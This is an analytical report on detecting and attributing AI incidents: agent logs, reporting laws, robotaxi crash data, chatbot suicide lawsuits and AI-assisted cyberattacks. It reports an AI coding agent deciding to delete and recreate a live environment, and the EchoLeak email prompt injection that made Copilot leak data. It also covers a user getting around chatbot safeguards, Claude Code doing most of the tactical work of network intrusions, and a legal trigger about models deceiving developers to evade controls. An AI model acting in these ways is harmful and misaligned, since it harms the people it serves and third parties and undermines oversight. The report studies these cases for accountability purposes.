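The most detailed account of what it takes to explain an AI incident is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and payment accounts. The paper borrows from the study of human error in aviation and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The chain can start with how the developer trained or set up the system. Circumstances then contribute, such as a web page with malicious instructions. The final cause is the agent's own error, such as overlooking a warning or misreading a request.

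To trace this chain, an investigator needs three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs**, covering the prompts, any outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software.
- **System documentation and access**, including the exact model version, a history of changes, and in serious cases the software or the model itself, so that the investigator can run the incident again.
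- **Tool information**, meaning which tools the agent had, what it tried to do with them, what errors came back and how it got access.

Outsiders can get only a small part of this information. Developers publish general descriptions of their models, many tools have public manuals, and users can save their own conversations. But normally only the developer or deployer has access to the agent's reasoning, the surrounding software and the change history. Public incident databases don't systematically include any of the three kinds of information.

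Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Outsiders can tell from public information that Copilot's filters did not stop the instructions on the way in or the data on the way out, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. These errors might need different fixes, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

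Full access to records may not settle the cause either. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had all the records and still concluded only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They would also keep logs longer when an agent makes purchases, helps with financial decisions or reads about weapons, even if nobody has reported a problem. They accept that zero-retention contracts may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strict eligibility rules so that fewer incidents happen under these contracts.

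### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In a dispute over an outage at Amazon, the company had the most to lose and also held all the records. On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The more serious one, in mid-December 2025, took down a customer-facing system for 13 hours. According to Reuters' summary of the report, published in The Standard as *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

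Amazon replied that the event was brief and caused by user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo responded that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did.

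The two accounts could both be right. Amazon doesn't appear to deny that its engineers were using Kiro or that the system went down. It argues that the fault lay in overly broad permissions given to the tool or to the engineer using it. The Financial Times focuses on which actor took the destructive step. If both are right, the outage required both the broad permissions and the decision to delete.

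It is harder to say whether Kiro contributed materially, but based on the published facts, it probably made the outage markedly more likely. If Kiro chose to delete the environment, AI played a part in the outage, even though Amazon's wording makes it sound like the leak through faulty access controls that the AI Incident Database's guide excludes because AI played no part. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted a live system to fix a fault in it, but most would presumably have looked for a less drastic fix first.

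Amazon most likely has records that could make that "probably" much firmer. Kiro's log would show what the engineers asked for, what Kiro proposed and whether anyone approved the deletion. If an engineer had read the plan and agreed to it, Amazon's account would look much better. The history of the access settings would show whether the permissions were an isolated mistake or normal for Kiro's users. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released it, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

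Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro. It also developed Kiro, used it and operated the system that failed, so no other company had a log to compare with Amazon's. The unnamed sources may have had a grievance, because Amazon had been steering its engineers towards Kiro when many would have preferred competitors' tools, according to Gizmodo.

The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless lists the case as *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) and classifies it as an incident caused by an AI malfunction. Its AI-generated summary attributes the outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, although in the newspaper's account the engineers had allowed the tool to make changes. The summary treats the tool as the cause despite mentioning Amazon's denial. Any count of the monitor's entries will therefore include the case as a recognized AI harm. It may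 well be one, but nobody outside Amazon has seen the evidence that would settle the question.

### Who must report

A legal duty to report could take this decision away from the company. The main duties in the European Union and the United States are as follows.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National authority, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure) | No duty to publish |
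| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | A "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized annual summary, from 2027 |
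| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | As in California | State office, within 72 hours | No duty to publish reports |

The EU's rules are the broadest, but most of them do not yet apply. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in products, to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. With the 90-day average delay assumed earlier, keeping logs for six months would preserve about 86% of those that investigators ask for, compared with 28% for 30 days. But the July amendments postponed all three articles, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary chatbot normally isn't a high-risk system, so its provider could keep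 deleting logs after 30 days even then.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. This duty wasn't formally postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect for now because the provisions that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. The Commission's guidance on the article was due in August 2025, and a draft came out that September. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of risks and public trust among the aims of reporting. After the July 2026 amendments, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft.

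Even when Article 73 takes full effect, reporting will depend on somebody having already attributed the harm to AI. A provider must report once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The final deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If nobody connects deaths in a hospital with the hospital's software, no report is due. The article therefore does more for disclosure than for detection or AI attribution. It does protect some evidence, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings.

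The article also leaves some reporting to other laws. For AI in medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. In the invented case of the Portuguese hospital, the scan-sorting software would be a medical device, so its vendor would report the deaths under the rules for medical devices, and those reports might never be included in any count of AI incidents.

None of the Act applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it does not cover any logs of military AI use, such as the American armed forces' classified use of Anthropic's Claude.

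Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and has applied since August 2025. The July amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will receive serious-incident reports too. That should help, since one office would see similar failures from several countries. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

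The American laws cover far fewer events. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the files that make it work, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

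The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident to which the model materially contributed. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that caused $300 million in damage, carried out by criminals who used a model to write their tools. But the clause on deception, unlike most of the EU's triggers, covers some events in which nobody has been hurt yet.

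New York's legislators first set their own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version uses California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced the 72-hour deadline and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

China has had a reporting duty since 2023, but mainly for content. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, providers of generative AI must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content. Mengesha and colleagues don't count this as AI incident reporting, which they wrote in 2026 was required only in the EU, California and New York.

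None of these AI laws would clearly have required Amazon to report the Kiro outage. Nobody died, the disruption was reversible, and a coding tool that a company uses on its own systems is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### The case for wider reporting

Most lessons come from incidents too small to trigger such laws. In one hospital study cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A system that collects only the worst cases will have little data, and may miss a fault until it kills someone, even if it has nearly done so many times before.

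Mandatory reporting can also change how companies behave. When American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Many of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about data breaches.

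AI laws offer similar room for interpretation. A company that describes an outage as an access-control problem could argue that no AI incident took place. Carmakers have similarly denied in federal defect investigations that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. One remedy is to base the reporting requirement on something easy to observe. American regulators, for example, have required reports of crashes in which an automated driving system was in use shortly before impact. The company then reports that AI was present and leaves others to determine the cause.

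Voluntary schemes can draw reports from people who know about incidents but have no duty to disclose them. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots and others report to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. But a similar American railway scheme, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 railway companies. AI companies might behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also lack the unions that help run some of the aviation schemes.

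The simplest objection to wider reporting is that storing every action of millions of agents, and reading the reports, is expensive. If the threshold for reporting is too low, regulators will spend their time on trivial complaints, such as those about bad restaurant recommendations. Automated screening helps but misses a lot. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents.

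Privacy is a more serious problem. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a log that would help to explain one death also contains the conversations of everyone who came to no harm. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Anthropic's safeguards for the logs it now requires are reasonable. By default no employee can read them, and the company records all access so that reviewers can't hide it. But no safeguard on stored data can help a hospital or law firm keep a promise to its clients that nobody else will store their data.

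Companies also worry that their reports will be used against them. A detailed account of an incident might reveal trade secrets, show attackers how to repeat it or help a plaintiff's lawyer draft a complaint. If the law punishes companies for what they find, some may look less carefully or keep fewer logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* concludes that a single system seldom achieves both learning and accountability, and that achieving both may require separate systems, one confidential and one with penalties.

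These objections are stronger against publishing logs than against keeping them. A provider could keep logs for six months, encrypted and unread, and release them only to an investigator with a court order. This would still put privacy at risk, since stored data can leak and governments can demand it, but much less than routine disclosure would. It would help most with harms that people are slow to connect with AI, because a 30-day log is usually gone by the time anyone thinks to ask about a chatbot.

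## Chatbots and self-driving cars: harms with an identifiable AI system

When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, or a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, people usually know which AI product was in use. A record of what it did usually survives in the car's data or on the user's phone. The AI's role should therefore be easier to recognize here than in any other domain, but someone still has to examine the record to determine whether the AI contributed to the harm.

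### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has ordered certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order now names 106 companies and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time.

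NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) can require a company to report a crash if the vehicle's automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the automation on also counts. The company must report within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and they report many lesser crashes monthly.

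The company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified it and knows of it only from a customer's complaint or a newspaper article. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day per violation. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, with some redactions. A driverless car's crash can therefore get through most of the filters described earlier even if no journalist takes an interest.

Mengesha and colleagues found 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in this data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury. The number of incidents nearly doubled, but by their estimate the distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5 (they report 5.4).

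The mileage is the less reliable part of this calculation because NHTSA doesn't collect it. For 2025, the researchers started from the mileage totals announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and guessed its share of all autonomous driving. An industry estimate gave Waymo about 49% of the miles, but it accounted for 68% of the crash reports, so they used the average. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles with the 49% share and about 7.5 with the 68% share. The rate fell in either case, but the exact size of the drop is unknown.

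The reporting rules also changed midway through the comparison. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit the automated car, if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. The new rules also ended most duplicate reports. Both changes would lower the 2025 count even if the cars drove as before. To match the 2024 rate, however, companies would have had to report about 740 more incidents in 2025. The new rules probably didn't remove that many in six and a half months, so at least part of the improvement is likely real.

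NHTSA has since decided not to change the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, it rejected requests to collect mileage, saying that the order is an early-warning mechanism and was never meant for comparing companies. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation. Without one, the current version will lapse in April 2028.

The agency expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, more than five times the 2025 figure. Without mileage data, the public won't be able to tell from the reports whether such an increase comes from worse driving or more driving.

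### Why a crash report does not show cause

A driver might take over from the automation on a motorway, change lanes and hit a lorry 20 seconds later. If an airbag goes off, the manufacturer must report the crash, even if the driver was entirely at fault. The same applies if a van runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In both cases the report correctly shows that automation had been on, but the AI did not cause the crash.

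NHTSA keeps the 30-second reporting window because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and because drivers can be confused about which of them is in charge. If a report were required only when the automation was on at the moment of impact, a system could steer the car into danger and return control to the driver two seconds before the crash, and the crash would not have to be reported.

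Excluding minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car should remove many irrelevant cases. It will also remove some relevant ones, since an automated car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. NHTSA accepts that even a stationary automated vehicle can contribute to a crash, and points out that serious crashes must still be reported.

Investigators of these crashes start with good evidence because automated driving systems usually have several cameras and sensors and record much of what happens. An engineer can often work out when the car detected a pedestrian and whether braking a second earlier would have prevented the collision. This makes the but-for question much easier to answer than in most other domains.

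Level 2 systems leave poorer evidence. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, many of them record little about whether the automation was engaged. Most of the cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention the automation. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are just as dangerous, so ranking manufacturers by their reports would partly measure how well they keep records.

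### How a suicide comes to be linked to a chatbot

No equivalent order covers chatbots, and the incident laws now in force would rarely apply to a single suicide. The family is therefore usually the first to recognize that a chatbot was involved.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had started using for schoolwork. In August they sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. The case gained recognition that same day, about four and a half months after his death, when the New York Times published a long article about him. Other news organizations followed, and the case was added to the AI Incident Database (AIID).

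The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content before he died. If so, the company's software detected the danger, but the public learned of it only because his parents opened his phone. If he had deleted the conversations, or his parents had been unable to unlock the phone, his death would probably have been recorded as one of the roughly 49,000 suicides in the United States each year, with no mention of AI.

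OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the user had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. It also said that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Both sides are therefore relying on the same record, but the public has seen only extracts from it.

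### Whether the chatbot contributed

The transcript proves that Adam Raine discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but it can't show whether he would have died without it. Suicides usually have several causes, and people who are already suicidal are more likely to raise the subject with a chatbot, so the conversations may be a symptom of the crisis as well as a possible cause.

Chatbot use is also too common to prove much by itself. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental-health support at least once a week. If a third of the Americans who die by suicide had done the same, about 16,000 people a year would leave behind such conversations, even if chatbots had no effect on suicide.

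Timing is somewhat better evidence. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A conversation on the last night is more likely to have contributed to her death than one a year earlier. But timing doesn't settle the question either, because a person in crisis may turn to whatever is available at that hour.

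OpenAI's arguments in the Raine case are stronger against the claim that ChatGPT was the sole cause than against the claim that it materially contributed. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not go on to kill themselves, so a chatbot that persuades a boy not to tell his mother could make his death markedly more likely. A hundred referrals to a helpline wouldn't necessarily undo that. The referrals might still have delayed his death, and a list of ChatGPT's worst replies leaves out that possible benefit. From the public evidence, a material contribution seems plausible but unproven.

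An earlier case shows why even a full transcript can be hard to interpret. In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that such a relationship can end in harm without any one message crossing a safety threshold. Investigators may therefore find no single reply to blame, whereas after a crash they can work back from the moment of impact.

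The study records the harm in this case as loss of life and the main failure as over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design. The two appeared together in the reporting, but the researchers don't claim that one caused the other. They also treat their failure categories as provisional because the two people who assigned them agreed only moderately often. Of the study's 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 came from the OECD's automated news monitor and only 47 from AIID. The collection helps show which harms to children reach the news, but it can't show how many deaths chatbots have caused.

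### What the lawsuits may settle

A court can hear experts from both sides and order a company to produce its logs, so a trial is probably the best chance of an informed judgement about cause. Many cases will never reach trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including the one over the 14-year-old's death, so the courts did not rule on cause.

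*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers from the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and their co-counsel filed four more suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after about a dozen earlier ones. California's courts are handling many of the cases against the company together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits, though the outlet is small and the figure may not be exact.

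One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) publicized the complaint two days after filing it, and press coverage followed. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The count is much weaker evidence of how the conversations affected Mathias than of what they were about. According to KQED, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

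In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a judge accepts that argument, the case can end before any court decides whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. A dismissal on those grounds would therefore not be evidence that the chatbot played no part.

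OpenAI could also lose to the states, which can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product killed a particular person. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on the same October day as the families, and Florida had sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix also note that the eight October suits share the same counsel and large identical passages. A database that entered each suit separately would count much the same allegations eight times.

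### A handful of cases and millions of conversations

Very few conversations that go wrong reach a database, even when the product is known and a transcript survives. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. They found two for 2024, both suicides. Of the twelve entries they found for 2025, only six described individual people who had died, harmed themselves or considered suicide. The other six were safety tests and reports about general patterns. The OECD's monitor yielded one individual case for 2024 and the three already mentioned for 2025.

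These cases are few compared with the 2.4 million harmful conversations that the researchers estimated for 2024 and the 4 million for 2025. The researchers got these estimates by multiplying several published figures, not by counting conversations. The steps are easiest to follow for a single week at each end of the period.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
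| Americans among them (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| American users of all chatbots, scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of responses that OpenAI would call undesired | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with undesired responses that week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, the weekly number was about the same at the end of the two years as at the start, even though use grew sevenfold. The annual total rose because the number of users grew quickly in the first half of 2025, while the rate of bad responses stayed at 60% until August. Filling in the months between the same way gives a peak of roughly 140,000 a week in July 2025.

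The 0.15% comes from a single OpenAI statement in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot. It counts users each week, so someone who has three such conversations in a week is counted once, and someone whose conversation runs into the next week is counted twice. It also misses people who never explicitly say they are thinking of suicide. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot.

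The response rates are even less certain. OpenAI measured them on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its models probably do better on ordinary ones, so 60% may be much too high. Other companies' rates could be higher or lower. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Companion services such as Character.AI have far fewer users, but many of those users are teenagers, and the chatbots tend to agree with users.

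These errors could be large without closing the gap. If the true rate of bad responses in 2024 was 6% instead of 60%, there would still have been 240,000 such conversations, compared with two cases in AIID.

Dividing six cases by 4 million conversations doesn't give the recognition probability for chatbot deaths, because a bad response doesn't always lead to a death. A chatbot may, for example, have failed to mention a helpline to someone who came to no harm. If one in 100,000 of the bad conversations in 2025 contributed materially to a death, there would have been 40 deaths, and AIID's six individual cases would account for at most 15% of them. If the figure was one in a million, there would have been four deaths, and AIID could have captured them all.

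The lower figure for recognition seems more likely. The public heard of Adam Raine only because his conversations survived, his parents got into his phone and read them, and they were willing to sue and speak to reporters. Other families will have stopped at one of these steps, and some people who die have no family to look. The growing number of lawsuits also suggests that the databases had missed cases, though not all of the suits concern deaths.

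Better news coverage would help only a little in measuring harms this private. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring them requires surveys and company data. OpenAI's October 2025 figures were a first step, but they covered its models' responses, not what happened to users afterwards. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the chatbot records of people who died with those of similar people who survived, and they would need the cooperation of the companies that the families are suing.

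## Cyberattacks: finding the attacker does not show whether AI was used

Investigators can often work out who was behind a cyberattack, but the same evidence seldom shows whether an AI model helped. A company that has lost files to an intruder sees only commands arriving from a rented server, and a person, an ordinary script or an AI model could have produced them. After a robotaxi crash, by contrast, it is clear whose software was driving.

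### How investigators trace an intrusion

Investigators link cyberattacks to the same group by looking for shared clues. These include the servers used to send commands and receive stolen data, tools reused from one victim to the next, and habits such as the attackers' working hours, file names and choice of targets. Governments can add intelligence, such as intercepted messages, that private investigators don't have. None of these clues proves much alone, but if a new attack shares a server, an unusual tool and a naming habit with five earlier ones, the same group probably carried out all six.

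A 2026 investigation by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how analysts trace an attack. In April, an intruder was copying data out of a Mexican transport organization. The analysts looked up the address of the server receiving the data and found a domain name with an unusual prefix. They searched for the prefix and found two more servers and more domains, whose names suggested Mexican government targets. This let them connect victims, servers and dates. They gave the activity a code name but did not name a person or country behind it.

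Unit 42 learned about the use of AI partly by luck. One of the servers was running a program for chatting with AI models, which the attacker had left open to the internet. The other evidence was weaker. The intruder had repeatedly failed to copy some password files and had worked through a series of numbered scripts, which Unit 42 considers consistent with using a language model. But people also fix scripts by trial and error. In a related campaign in Brazil, intruders tried nine versions of one tool within two hours. That is fast for a programmer, unless each version changed only a setting.

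Victims have poor evidence of AI use because the AI often does its part away from their systems. A model may write malware weeks before the attack, and the victim receives only the finished program. Even when an AI agent carries out the attack live, its commands look much like a skilled person's, according to *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* by Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company. The digest also describes attackers exploiting one software flaw within 12 hours of its announcement, before anyone had published working attack code. Check Point takes this speed as a sign of AI, but a good team might have been as fast without it.

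### How AI use came to light in three cases

The provider of an AI model is in the best position to see it misused. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that customers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The intruders got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified the authorities.

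Anthropic could see from its own records that the intruders used AI, but it had to infer how much the AI did by itself. At the peak, the intruders' requests arrived several times per second, too fast for people to be directing each step. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages. The victims would have struggled to detect the AI's role because the intruders relied mostly on free security-testing tools that human intruders also use.

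The identity of the attackers is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own data. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. The public has only Anthropic's word on who the attackers were and whether they used AI, but the company's records are much better evidence of Claude's use than of Chinese state involvement. The records also cover only Claude, so they would not show whether the attackers used another company's model as well.

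The developer of VoidLink, malware for Linux servers, revealed AI's role by accident. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the malware was so well made that analysts first took it for a large project by an advanced group. They then found source code and planning documents on a server the developer had left open. Taken at face value, the documents supported the analysts' first guess, because they set out more than 30 weeks of work for three teams.

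But the analysts had watched the malware grow much faster than that. Dates in the files indicated that the project started in late November 2025 and had more than 88,000 lines of code by 4 December. The developer had also copied some instruction files that his AI coding tool saves automatically. Check Point concluded that one person had probably built VoidLink with the tool in under a week, and that the three teams existed only in a plan written by AI.

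As a test, the analysts gave the planning documents to the same coding tool, and it began to produce code resembling VoidLink's. The result supports their conclusion, but it also suggests that attackers will be harder to identify from their code. If two strangers can get similar malware by giving a model similar plans, similar code is weaker evidence that one group was behind two attacks. High-quality malware is also weaker evidence of a state or a large criminal organization than it used to be. Check Point's account covers how someone made the malware, not harm done with it, so VoidLink is better evidence about attribution than about damage.

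In early 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security was searching publicly accessible material for signs of current attacks when it found an attacker's long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems, according to Claims Journal (2026). Gambit announced the breach on 25 February and published its detailed findings, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, in April.

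According to Check Point Research, the material from servers the attacker controlled showed a single operator breaking into nine government agencies between late December and mid-February. He wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands. The stolen data included documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records.

Outsiders have been able to check this case better than Anthropic's. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* confirms that the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, though it may have meant only those it had identified as violations.

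Despite this unusually full record, nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and Gambit doubts that a foreign government was involved. Among the supposed victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The OECD's incident monitor still counts the case. The monitor's AI-generated explanation in *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) mentions the denials but treats the theft as real because of the researchers' evidence.

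Normally somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can ask whether AI contributed to it. But where agencies had noticed nothing, the record of AI use revealed the breach.

### The attacks on Minnesota's water systems

In late July 2026, attackers tampered with the control technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. An operator in the town of Braham found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Michigan then reported attacks on nine of its systems, and the FBI soon knew of incidents in at least seven states. Many of the attacks did little damage. Michigan's systems kept operating safely, and Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity, even if the water never stopped.

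The public investigation focused on who was responsible. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (Casey, 2026) notes that federal agencies had warned of Iranian attacks on water systems the week before. Investigators had also linked earlier attacks on one maker's industrial software to a group associated with Iranian intelligence, according to Facilities Dive, and the Minnesota incidents resembled one another in timing and technology. But *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reports that in early August the federal government still had not officially confirmed the source.

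Whether the attackers had used AI was also unconfirmed as of mid-August, and proof that Iran was responsible would not settle it. An AI agent or an ordinary script could have searched for exposed controllers in thirty towns, and the pump in Braham would have stopped either way. The provider of a hosted model may have had a record of its use, but if the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves, the only record may be on a computer in Iran.

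Investigators also have less reason to find out whether AI was used. A utility needs to know how the intruder got in so it can keep them out, and a government needs to know which country to hold responsible, but neither usually needs to know whether a person or an AI wrote the script.

### Which attackers get noticed

Every AI-assisted operation in Check Point Research's digest for March and April was discovered because the attacker made a mistake or an AI provider was monitoring its service. The victims' own defences revealed none of them. Careful attackers who run their own models are therefore unlikely to appear among the known cases.

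The bias could be large. Suppose careless and careful groups carry out equally many AI-assisted attacks, and investigators discover the use of AI in 20% of the careless groups' attacks and 1% of the careful groups' attacks. Careless groups would then account for about 95% of the known cases. If careful groups were also more skilled, the public would underestimate how serious AI-assisted attacks are.

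Many criminals have stayed with commercial models because the alternatives were worse, which limits this bias. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum users complaining that models they ran themselves were expensive and unreliable, and a seller of hacking tools who called them more of a burden than a help. As long as that is true, even fairly careful attackers will leave records with a provider. As open-weight models improve, more attackers will be able to avoid this by running their own. According to the same digest, the most capable attackers already leave far fewer traces in the forums where researchers look.

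A provider's records can also identify the wrong user. An operation called Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins, collected the passwords and access keys that companies use for AI services. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider's log will show that AI was used but attribute the use to the company that owns the key. Even a confession may leave out the use of AI, because some criminals now rent attack services with AI built in and need not know about it.

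The known cases took between about two and seven months to become public.

| Case | Activity began | AI's part became public | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic's records |
| VoidLink | Late November 2025 | January 2026 | Files the developer left exposed |
| Mexican agencies | Late December 2025 | February 2026 | Conversations on the attacker's servers |
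| Bissa Scanner | September 2025 | April 2026 | An exposed server |

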